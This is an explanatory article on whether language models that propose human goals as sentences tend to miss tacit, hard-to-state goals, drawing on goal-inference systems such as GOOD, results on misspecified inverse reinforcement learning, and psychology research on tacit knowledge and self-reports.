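# Do language models that propose human goals in words miss the goals that are hard to say?

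## What does it mean for a language model to propose human goals in words?

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do or say. A household robot that sees someone take eggs, flour and sugar out of a cupboard has to guess that they want to bake a cake before it can help by fetching the milk. Designers of such systems used to list the possible goals themselves, but some now have a large language model write them as short texts, such as "wants a vanilla cake for twelve people". The system then weighs these candidate goals against the person's behaviour, choices or remarks. The proposer is the language model together with its prompt and sampling method.

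People also have tacit goals, which are goals or standards that guide their choices but that they do not or cannot state. A list of goals written in sentences may omit tacit goals more often than other goals. This is a conjecture, and most of the evidence about it is indirect.

### From behaviour to goals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. A reward function assigns a number to each possible experience. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). IRL is attractive because a reward function carries over to new circumstances where a copied habit would fail. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of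 the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In its example of a self-driving car, a program uses records of human driving to estimate how much each feature of the situation should count in the reward.

Behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes any behaviour optimal, and Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that infinitely many reward functions typically fit the same data. One way to handle this is to infer a probability distribution over reward functions, as Ramachandran and Amir did in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions.

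The same reasoning works when the goals are sentences. Write $g$ for a goal, $u$ for something the person says or does, and $G$ for the set of goals under consideration. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(g \mid u) \propto P(g) \times P(u \mid g)$$

Here $P(g)$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before the evidence came in, and $P(u \mid g)$ is the likelihood, the chance that a person with that goal would say or do $u$. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": to get probabilities that add up to one, the method divides each goal's product by the sum of the products for all the goals in $G$. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use an example with two goals, "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and a user who says "I'd like something sweet". Suppose that both goals start at one half, and that people who want cocoa would make this remark ten times in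 a hundred and people who want noodles once. Cocoa then rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

The sum in that division runs over the hypothesis space $G$, the set of goals to which the method can assign any probability. A goal outside $G$ stays at zero whatever the person says. Nobody can make $G$ complete. Ma and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect designers to think of every goal in advance, for any environment and any preference, and a computer cannot run through every possible sentence either. *MindZero* (2026) gives an infinite hypothesis space as one of two reasons why exact inference about a user's beliefs and goals can be intractable. The other is that computing the likelihoods takes a lot of computation, since each hypothesis requires simulating how someone who held it would plan. *MindZero* therefore trains a model to output a handful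 of good hypotheses with their probabilities.

Language models can help infer a person's goal by proposing candidates, which means adding them to the list under consideration, or by scoring candidates already on it. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model does the scoring. A person and a robot see a construction from different viewpoints, and the robot has to infer the person's private target. For each candidate target, the model predicts what the person would do, and a second call compares the prediction with what the person did. Proposed candidates need not be prose. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes Python programs, each a guess at the rule by which someone acts, and Bayesian inference then reweights them.

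### A complete system: GOOD

Ma and colleagues' system, GOOD ("Goals from Open-ended Dialogue"), does both jobs in words. A language model talks with a user while the system shops for groceries or moves objects around a simulated house.

The list of goals begins with a single entry, "Unspecified". In each round, the assistant asks a question and the user answers. The system then scores every goal $g$ on the list. It prompts the model to role-play as a person who wants $g$, rather than asking it what the user wants, and adds up the model's scores for how probable each token of the user's actual answer is. To get the likelihood $P(u \mid g)$, the paper divides the goal's total by the sum of the totals for all the goals on the list.

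The divisor is the same for every goal, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, and only the ratios between the goals' scores matter. This step requires access to the model's scores for any given text, so the experiments used the open model Llama 3 for it.

"Unspecified" takes part in the scoring like any other goal. Its prompt tells the model to role-play as a human and names no goal. Suppose that the list holds cocoa and noodles and the user says "I'd like something refreshing". A person with no particular goal is likelier to say this than a person set on cocoa or on noodles, so "Unspecified" comes out on top, and the system takes that as a sign that the list lacks something. It then calls the proposer, a language model whose prompt contains the current list, the transcript and the robot's task, and which returns goals to add. (How well such a placeholder notices a missing goal is an empirical question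 of its own.)

Each round, the system removes goals that a language model identifies as ones the robot should not pursue, along with any goal that has been the least likely for more than a set number of rounds. It then scores the remaining goals again and sends the few most likely to a planner, which chooses actions such as searching the inventory or adding an item to the cart. If "Unspecified" still ranks highest, the system takes no action and continues the conversation. The loop ends when the task is complete or after 20 rounds.

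The role-play step can draw on everything the model has learned about how people talk and behave, including regularities that no one has ever spelled out. But it can do so only for goals that the proposer has already listed as sentences, so it will miss a hard-to-say goal if the proposer doesn't put that goal into words.

Ma and colleagues first tested GOOD's scoring step by itself, on multiple-choice questions with five answers each. They had a model write four rephrasings of every answer, treated all 20 as goals, and checked which goal made the wording of the correct answer most probable. The smaller Llama model picked a rephrasing of the correct answer 94.4 percent of the time, and 93.2 percent when "Unspecified" was also on the list of goals. The larger model did somewhat worse. This shows that the method can match a remark to a paraphrase of it, which is much easier than inferring a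 person's motive from their conduct.

In the full experiments, GOOD clearly beat a version that replaced the probabilities with direct prompting. Its advantage was weaker over a version that kept no goals and just gave the planner the conversation. A language model acting as judge preferred GOOD's shopping baskets, but 13 sets of human ratings showed no significant difference. In the simulated house, neither the model judge nor the human raters found a significant difference. On this evidence, an explicit list of goals did not give people noticeably better help than the raw transcript.

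The experiments could not show anything about goals that are hard to put into words. Each user was a language model with a written "human profile", such as somebody who wants a chocolate cake and is allergic to gluten, or somebody who wants valuables moved into a safe. The user had no goals beyond that profile, and the raters judged the basket or the list of actions against the same profile. A goal that nobody can write down could not be included in the experiment, so a system that missed such goals every time would have lost no points.

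*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, drops the role-play. A language model now compares pairs of goal lists and picks the one that better fits the conversation, and the system tallies wins and losses. A placeholder named "Baseline", described to the model as an undefined "other", replaces "Unspecified". The model is prompted to propose vague goals as well as specific ones, and to make suggestions that go beyond what the user has said. One of the new profiles, a shopper who chooses food by tarot readings, "guided by mood and intuition", comes close to a tacit goal, but the profile still states the preference in two sentences that the simulated user can consult. Simulated users are also instructed not to reveal their preferences quickly, but they are still able to state them, so a few more questions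 will get the answer out.

One result in the later version hints that the difficulty lies in proposing options rather than choosing among them. On 30 quiz questions, pairwise comparison found the right answer every time when the list of 20 options was sure to contain it, but accuracy fell to 33 percent when a language model had to write the options itself. However, quiz answers are not goals, and a model that answered the questions directly got only 37 percent right, so the fall may largely reflect questions that the model could not answer.

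### Where the worry comes from

The doubt about goals in words is older than GOOD. It had been raised by February 2023 in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue what people want. The post's author had earlier argued that nobody can deduce the goals of a possibly irrational agent from behaviour alone. Someone who makes a bad chess move may be trying to win but playing poorly, or may be trying to lose. An observer needs extra assumptions, which the author called normative, to tell which.

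The post proposed that language models have picked up these assumptions from human text. The test was two questions to GPT-3. In the first, Garry Kasparov had made a weak move against the computer Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and GPT-3 answered that he wanted to win. In the second, he had made the same move against his young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage, and GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment. Both answers are sensible, but each prompt nearly stated the motive.

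One commenter suggested instead using the model to map goals to behaviour, then running that mapping backwards to find the goals that would explain what a person did. GOOD's role-play step does essentially this. But the commenter noted that the goals would have to be given to the model in language. Its training text may include descriptions of some reward functions, but probably not of the true one, which is "complex and hard to describe" and so lies outside the range of its training. The commenter also thought that written statements of the form "this person did X, so the goal must be Y" are rare and often wrong, whereas behaviour is easier to describe.

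Another participant argued the opposite, that language is already a rich model of the world people live in, and that sufficiently powerful models trained on humanity's text will learn comprehensive models of human values. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model may have learned enough about people to predict what they will choose and still, when asked for a list of likely goals, write the ones people usually write. Evidence that models know human values well would count against the commenter's doubt about training, but it wouldn't show which goals a proposer lists. Nobody in the thread offered data, and the remark about the true reward function was an aside in a list of possible challenges.

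### Expressibility bias

Expressibility bias is the conjectured tendency of a proposer to omit a goal more often the harder it is to put into words, among goals that people hold equally often. In a particular situation, such as choosing a flat, let $h(g)$ be the share of people who hold goal $g$, $d(g)$ the difficulty of describing it, and $q(g)$ the chance that at least one of the proposer's candidates states it. The conjecture is that at a fixed $h$, $q$ falls as $d$ rises. Missing goals are not enough to show this bias, because any finite list misses most goals. If $q$ stayed level as $d$ rose, the conjecture would be false for that proposer, however many goals it missed.

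The condition on $h$ matters because rare goals are likely to be missing from a short list whether or not they are hard to describe. A proposer that left out only rare goals would have no expressibility bias. Other causes can also look like expressibility bias. GOOD's removal step discards goals that look unsafe, and the later version caps each new list at eight elements.

The three quantities are hard to measure. The difficulty $d$ must be measured independently of the proposer, or the test would be circular. One could ask people who hold a goal to describe it, then see how long the description must be before strangers can predict those people's choices from it. The share $h$ must also be estimated from choices, because a survey that asks people for their goals will undercount the ones they cannot state. Someone must also decide whether a candidate such as "wants a place that feels like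 home" states the goal or only vaguely suggests it.

How hard a goal is to express also depends on the language. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare systems for representing goals by what each can express. They report a theorem that some ways of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be captured by any Markov reward, which depends only on the current state of affairs and not on the history. For example, someone uses one mug in the morning and one in the evening, and wants the two to match, both blue or both white. If the morning's blue and white mugs earn rewards $a$ and $b$, and the evening's earn $c$ and $d$, then the matching days earn $a+c$ and $b+d$, and the mismatched days earn $a+d$ and $b+c$. Both pairs add up to $a+b+c+d$, so the matching days cannot both earn more than both mismatched days unless the evening's state includes a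 record of the morning's mug. English can express this goal in one short sentence, so words are not always worse than numerical rewards at expressing goals.

How much a description conveys also depends on who reads it. A husband can follow the instruction "the way we had it last time", but a caterer who wasn't there can't. In GOOD, the relevant reader is the role-playing model, because a candidate goal affects the scoring only through that model's interpretation of it.

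### Four ways to lose a goal

A person's real goal can fail to guide a system that works from written candidate goals. This can happen for quite different reasons, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

There may be no short text that captures a person's goal. A woman going through photographs of her sister keeps the ones that "look like her". She decides quickly and consistently, but no paragraph she could write would let a stranger sort the photographs as she does. Psychologists have studied people whose choices follow standards they cannot report, and their experiments show how common such cases are likely to be. Preference data can also provide evidence. If a neural network trained directly on people's choices predicts those choices better than any set of written criteria does, it may have learned something that the criteria could not express.

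Often, though, people could easily put a goal in words but don't. Someone who asks a neighbour to collect a coat from the dry cleaner wants it back without the hem having dragged along the pavement, but doesn't need to say so. Research on what written text leaves out is relevant to such goals, as are tests of whether language models can name the unstated requirements of a request. If models can, the absence of these goals from the training text is less of a handicap than the Alignment Forum commenter feared.

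A model may also fail to propose goals that people write about freely. For example, a man may join a gym mainly to have somewhere to be in the evenings, a motive familiar from novels and advice columns. A model asked why he joined may list only fitness, weight and health, in ten different phrasings. Measurements of how varied a model's outputs are can help detect this loss, which should be the easiest to repair, since a different prompt or a larger sample may bring the goal up. The loss counts as expressibility bias only if the missing goals tend to be harder to describe, and a model that repeats the most common answer could just as well drop goals that are easy to describe.

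Finally, a list can include the right sentence without settling what to do. One of the household profiles in Ma and colleagues describes a person who finds "a bit of creative mess" inspiring and wants help with arranging the desk. A robot that ranks that exact sentence first still has to determine whether three open books should stay where they are. It could therefore arrange the desk wrongly even if the proposer had no expressibility bias. The outcome here depends on the executor, the model or rule that turns written principles into decisions. The relevant experiments give different executors the same text and compare their decisions.

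## What happens when the true goal is missing from the list?

If a list of candidate goals lacks the person's real goal, Bayesian inference still divides all the probability among the listed goals, even if they all explain the behaviour badly. The goal that explains it best gets most of the probability, and more evidence usually increases its share.

### Ten dinners

A woman eats out on ten evenings and can choose among five restaurants. An assistant program has two candidate goals for her, "wants the cheapest meal" and "wants the nearest restaurant", and starts by giving each a probability of one half. The restaurants all charge about the same, so a person looking for the cheapest meal would pick any one of them with probability 0.2. One is slightly nearer than the rest, and a person looking for the nearest would pick it with probability 0.3. The woman picks that restaurant every evening,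 but she does so because she feels at ease there, and this goal isn't on the list. A person with her goal would pick it with probability 0.8. (All the figures are invented.)

Each dinner multiplies the odds of "nearest" against "cheapest" by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. After ten dinners the odds are $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, which gives "nearest" a probability of about 98 percent. But "nearest" explains her choices poorly. It gives all ten together a probability of $0.3^{10}$, about six in a million, whereas her real goal gives them $0.8^{10}$, about 11 percent. The assistant calculates the six in a million, but the final division in Bayes' rule keeps only the ratio between the listed goals.

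Evidence can correct a very poor prior, but only for a goal that is on the list. Suppose the list had included her real goal with a prior of only 1 percent, and the other two goals had split the remaining 99 percent equally. After the same ten dinners, the probability of her real goal would have been 99.7 percent. Even with a prior of one in a million, it would have passed 99 percent within 20 such dinners.

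The assistant's 98 percent therefore measures how much better "nearest" fits than "cheapest", not whether the list is complete. This matters because a system that asks questions only while its confidence is low would have stopped asking by the tenth dinner.

### The long run

The general result concerns what happens as the evidence piles up. Let $p(u)$ be the actual probability that the person does $u$, and $p_g(u)$ the probability that goal $g$ assigns to it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the goal's predictions are from the behaviour:

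$$D(p \,\|\, p_g) = \sum_u p(u) \log \frac{p(u)}{p_g(u)}$$

The divergence $D(p \,\|\, p_g)$ is zero if the predictions match the behaviour exactly and positive otherwise. Each independent choice $u$ changes the log odds of goal $g$ against goal $h$ by $\log p_g(u) - \log p_h(u)$. On average, this change is $D(p \,\|\, p_h) - D(p \,\|\, p_g)$, so the odds increasingly favour the goal with the smaller divergence, and its probability approaches one.

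In the restaurant example, suppose that the woman goes to her favourite 80 percent of the time in the long run and to each of the others 5 percent of the time. "Cheapest" gives each restaurant 20 percent, while "nearest" gives her favourite 30 percent and the others 17.5 percent each. The divergence is about 0.83 for "cheapest" and 0.53 for "nearest". The difference is 0.30, so a typical dinner multiplies the odds of "nearest" over "cheapest" by about 1.35. Neither divergence is close to zero, but only the difference between them affects those odds.

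Berk (1966) was the first to study how the posterior behaves in the long run under misspecification, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* extends the result to very large hypothesis spaces, where the posterior gathers near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence among those the prior allows. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that such spaces need extra conditions.

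The result needs much weaker conditions for a finite list of sentences. It holds if the list stays fixed, the choices are independent, every goal gives some probability to everything the person does, and one goal has a strictly smaller divergence than the rest. Lists written by a language model can break some of these conditions. If the list contains both "wants the nearest restaurant" and "doesn't want to walk far", they may make nearly the same predictions, and the evidence then can't separate them. The probability is split between them, so the method can look less certain than it is that the person wants somewhere close. A system such as GOOD also changes its list during the conversation, so the result applies only to the stretches between changes.

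The goal with the smallest divergence best predicts the behaviour observed so far, but acting on it needn't please the person. "Nearest" has the smallest divergence here because the woman's favourite restaurant happens to be close to her. If she travels to another city, the assistant will send her to the restaurant beside her hotel. IRL was attractive because a reward function should carry over to new circumstances, but a substitute goal can fail to carry over even when it predicts familiar behaviour quite well.

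### A robot with a missing feature

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this kind of mistake with a robot arm that carries a cup and that people correct by pushing. The robot scores each path by a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the table, and adjusts the weights after a push. In the paper's opening example, a woman pushes the arm to move it farther from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. Because the push also moves the arm closer to the table, the robot learns to stay close to the table for the rest of the path.

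Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to estimate whether a push is relevant to any feature that the robot knows. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the push that the person gave. Someone who wants the arm lower presses straight down and wastes little effort. Someone who pushes it mostly sideways has wasted a lot of effort if all she wanted was to lower it, so she probably wanted something else. If $u_H$ is the person's push, $u_H^*$ the gentlest equivalent and $k$ the number of dimensions in which the person can push, the estimate is

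$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u_H^*\|^2\right)}$$

Suppose a person gives a seven-jointed arm a push with a squared size of 10. If the gentlest equivalent push has a squared size of 9.5, $\hat\beta$ is 7, but if it has a squared size of 2, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.4. The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the push is relevant, using example pushes whose relevance the researchers already knew. It then changes its weights by the usual amount if the push is certainly relevant, by nothing if it is certainly irrelevant, and by an amount in between otherwise.

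To test the estimate, the researchers had 12 people push the arm once per run to change its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then calculated what $\hat\beta$ would have been for robots that knew about different features. The estimate was significantly higher when the push was meant to change a feature the robot knew about (p = 0.0017). The other pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a lot that people did not intend to teach it.

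In a further study, 12 participants corrected both an ordinary robot and the cautious one, without knowing how either worked. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, it lacked the feature participants had to correct. The researchers measured regret, the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path. The cautious robot had significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two robots did not differ significantly when it was present (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot (p = 0.0046), but did not find it significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46).

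The survey answers fit the method, which stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one. Bobu's group acknowledged this limit in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), where a person tries to keep a coffee mug upright and the robot knows only about distance from the table. The robot discounts the person's correction but doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

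These experiments show what can happen when a goal is left out, but they give little evidence about whether the omitted goals tend to be tacit ones. The study had only 12 participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the desired path in advance. The missing features were easy to describe and were missing only because the researchers had left them out. The test of relevance also requires a measure of wasted effort, which researchers can get from a push but usually not from a remark. Some everyday behaviour does allow such a measure. For example, a man who drives past two supermarkets to reach a third has wasted petrol if he only wants the nearest.

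### Acting on an incomplete goal

The harm from a missing goal depends on what the system does with the goals it has. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete goal must eventually leave a person worse off. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot's reward includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

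Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's changes to the world settle down, every attribute that the reward leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could give up a little more of that attribute in return for more of one that the reward does mention. For example, a program might search for flats at a fixed rent, with instructions to maximise floor area and minimise the commute. If daylight costs money, the program will keep trading daylight for floor area until no daylight is left.

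This needn't be a disaster, because the person may gain more from the space than she loses in light. A disaster requires two further conditions. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimisation then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whatever the optimisation method and whichever attributes the reward mentions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but reward only two of these. Overall utility rises at first and then falls, whichever two they choose.

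The theorem applies to written goals if the system converts them into a fixed score that depends only on what the text mentions and then optimises that score without limit. A language model given "wants a bigger flat near work" might instead use what people usually expect of a flat to reject a windowless basement, even though the text doesn't mention daylight. The omission then matters less because the model has supplied the missing attribute. A grocery assistant is also unlikely to optimise long enough to reach the theorem's limit, and buying the wrong brand of tea would do limited harm.

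The paper also offers two ways to avoid the disaster. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute as it is, any improvement in a suitable reward is a real improvement for the person. This requires the robot to protect a large set of attributes without knowing what they are. Alternatively, the person can revise the reward at regular intervals, so that it always covers what she currently cares about most. That works if the robot moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If it may waste them, the best guarantee is a gain of zero, from switching it off immediately. A person with a tacit goal may also find revision difficult, because she can tell the robot to stop when a flat feels wrong but can't say what the new reward should include. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation power to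 reduce such risks, and such a limit doesn't require anyone to name the missing goal.

### When the list is complete but the inference still fails

A system can also infer the wrong goal from a complete list if its model of how goals produce behaviour is wrong. In Bayes' rule, this error is in the likelihood $P(u \mid g)$, not in the set $G$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some error of this kind is unavoidable, since a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

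How much error an inference about goals can tolerate depends on its model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model in which people always act optimally tolerates none. A Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Even when this model is wrong about how a person chooses, it can recover which behaviour is best for her, provided that she takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. It can recover how she ranks all possible courses of action only if it is wrong about nothing except how consistently she chooses.

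*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny error about a person's discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count, can badly mislead an observer trying to infer her goal. Suppose a reward function gives 990 for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty is worth 990 on entry, so the two cancel and the person ignores the room. With a factor of 0.98, the penalty would be worth only 980, and each visit would bring a net reward of 10. An observer who assumes 0.98 will see her ignore the room and reject her true reward function. The paper proves a similar result for errors about what actions lead to.

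These negative theorems don't carry over directly to a short list of sentences. The results on the discount factor and on the effects of actions use the set of all reward functions. The result on small changes in behaviour needs a set that includes every reward function of some fixed size. A proposer is unlikely to write that a person wants to gain 990 for entering the kitchen and lose 1,000 for leaving it. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set may remove such troublesome cases, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward, and their framework assumes that it does. A short list therefore offers some protection against the errors these theorems describe, but makes it more likely that the true goal is missing.

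Skalse and Abate showed in the earlier paper that the positive results do carry over to smaller sets. For written goals, this requires the true goal to be on the list and every sentence to stand for a definite reward function. A sentence like "wants a place that feels like home" may not stand for one.

The system may also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. The robot could make this mistake even with "wants good value" on its list. Adding more goals wouldn't fix this, and might even lead the robot to a stranger explanation for her choice.

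Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four small grid worlds, with the true reward always among the robot's hypotheses. They measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's actual options. When the best option was in both the person's set and the robot's, regret averaged 0.04 if the robot knew of only some of the person's options and −0.04 if it imagined extra ones. The robot did worst when it wrongly thought the best option was available to the person and also didn't know about some options she had. Regret then averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7. The person's choice could be the worst option on the robot's list, in which case the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

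They also proved that average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the two sets are as likely to be swapped as not. Under these symmetrical conditions, every harmful mistake is offset by an equally likely helpful one. The proof works by swapping the sets, so it would also apply to goals written in words. But it compares two robots with the same list of goals, so it doesn't rule out harm when a goal is missing from that list.

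### Are near misses harmless?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about wrong models of behaviour. They describe a reward function by its parameters, with $\theta^*$ for the true values and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. They write $\pi^*$ for the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ for the model's prediction of it, given the true reward. They prove that

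$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

The right side averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the situations that the person meets. Halving this average halves the upper limit on the average error in the reward, so better models of people should help us infer rewards more accurately. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if increasing a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best. Without log-concavity, they can construct cases where a tiny error in the model produces a large error in the reward, though they consider such cases contrived.

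The researchers tested the idea on simulated people and on ten real people, who played a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the estimate of the pad's position improved, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

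Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions usually fit real data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues barely examine when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. If every reward is tiny, reversing every sign changes the numbers very little but turns the person's best outcome into her worst.

Hong and colleagues' result doesn't cover lists that contain only near misses. In the landing game, the pad could be anywhere along a line and the method could consider every position, so the true goal was always among the candidates. If the list lacks the true goal, even a perfect model of human behaviour would lead only to the best goal on the list. Acting on that goal may do more than a little harm, even if it differs only slightly from the true one. Hong and colleagues give no limit on the harm, because an unfamiliar environment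 can amplify a slight disagreement between two reward functions.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a simple example of this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent must pass through an unpleasant state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward, and then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps. Each round then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the inferred reward is correct except that it assigns +1 to the unpleasant state. Under this reward, repeating the round would earn about 0.21 per step, while staying in the unpleasant state would earn 1. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result.

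This kind of error is easy to make because people often choose things for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards from choices can mistake the value of what a state leads to for the reward of the state itself. In their example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the list has only "enjoys vegetables", that goal will predict many of her choices well.

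An assistant with the wrong goal will do little harm if it cooks the vegetables Alice usually chooses, at least while her circumstances stay the same. It will do worse if it has to find her something new, because it will serve more vegetables when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

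## Do people have goals they cannot put into words?

Alice could have said that she eats vegetables for her health if the assistant had asked. Expressibility bias would matter most for goals that people hold but cannot state even when asked. For decades, philosophers and psychologists have looked for knowledge that people cannot put into words, but they have mostly studied skills and the causes of choices, and only sometimes goals.

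### Skills and goals

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was that we can recognise a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. He added that the police can extract some of this knowledge by having a witness put together a likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The witness still can't explain how he matches the pictures to his memory.

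Goals may work the same way. A woman who can't say what she wants from a flat may still recognise it in a sentence someone else has written. A system that shows people candidate goals could use this, but only if the proposer has written a sentence that describes what the person wants.

The sociologist Harry Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) classifies tacit knowledge by why it stays tacit. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but isn't, because people keep it secret, take it for granted or don't realise that the listener lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is held in the body. Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community, and people pick it up by living in it. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes collective knowledge, because cities differ in what cyclists and drivers expect of each other.

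Much of this knowledge is skill. A cyclist can't explain how she balances, but her goal is to stay upright, which is easy to say. We can separate a skill from a goal by asking whether the person would be satisfied if someone else did the work. A baker who is happy to use machine-kneaded dough doesn't need her assistant to know how she kneads. But she may still press the dough with her thumb and send some batches back. Her sense of touch then sets the standard for the dough. "Wants springy dough" describes part of that standard, but a stranger with only those words would probably accept some batches she would reject.

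Relational tacit knowledge includes many ordinary goals, such as getting a coat back from the dry cleaner without a dirty hem. The owner can state such a goal as soon as someone asks. With collective tacit knowledge, people can often name the goal but not everything it involves. For example, the candidate "wants to dress suitably for the funeral" states a mourner's goal, though nobody could list every garment that would offend. If a system has that candidate on its list but chooses a bright yellow tie, the error is in the executor. The best examples of goals that no short text captures are therefore standards of touch, sight and hearing, like the baker's.

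### Reasons that people get wrong

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) makes the best-known case that people don't know why they choose as they do. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. A study of 378 people judging four different nightgowns also found that people favoured items on the right.

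Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, compared people's explanations with those of outsiders. Women read a long file about a job applicant and judged her intelligence, her flexibility, her sympathy for others and how much they liked her. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each detail had affected their judgements. Their answers correlated 0.94 with the actual effects for intelligence, but only between −0.31 and 0.14 for the other three judgements. Observers who were given only a brief summary of each detail, not the file, gave much the same answers as the readers, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99.

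Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a judgement infer a plausible cause from ideas common in their culture, rather than observing the actual cause. Their explanations are right for judgements of intelligence, because people broadly agree on what counts as evidence of it. A language model trained on human text has presumably learned many of the same ideas. If so, it would tend to propose the reasons that people give, whether or not those reasons guided their choices.

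These results are weaker evidence for tacit goals than they first appear. Position influenced which stockings the shoppers chose, but choosing by position was not their goal. The influence is also easy to put into words, as in "prefers whatever is on the right." In all but two of their studies, Nisbett and Wilson varied something verbal, so that participants would be less likely to know about an influence but lack the words for it. They also granted that people know a good deal about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

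One passage in Nisbett and Wilson's paper comes close to describing expressibility bias. They suggest that we judge other people partly by posture, gaze, distance and tone of voice, but tend to overlook these cues when we explain our judgements because we have few words for them. For example, a man might choose a doctor because of the way she sits while he talks, then say he chose her for her qualifications. Nisbett and Wilson offered this as a likely source of error but did not test it.

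Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, dispute even the stockings result. Shoppers usually look along a row from left to right. Suppose they compare each pair with the previous one and switch if the new pair seems no worse. With identical stockings, this rule leads to the pair on the far right. The shoppers would then be correct to say that they had judged quality, not position. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and picks the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

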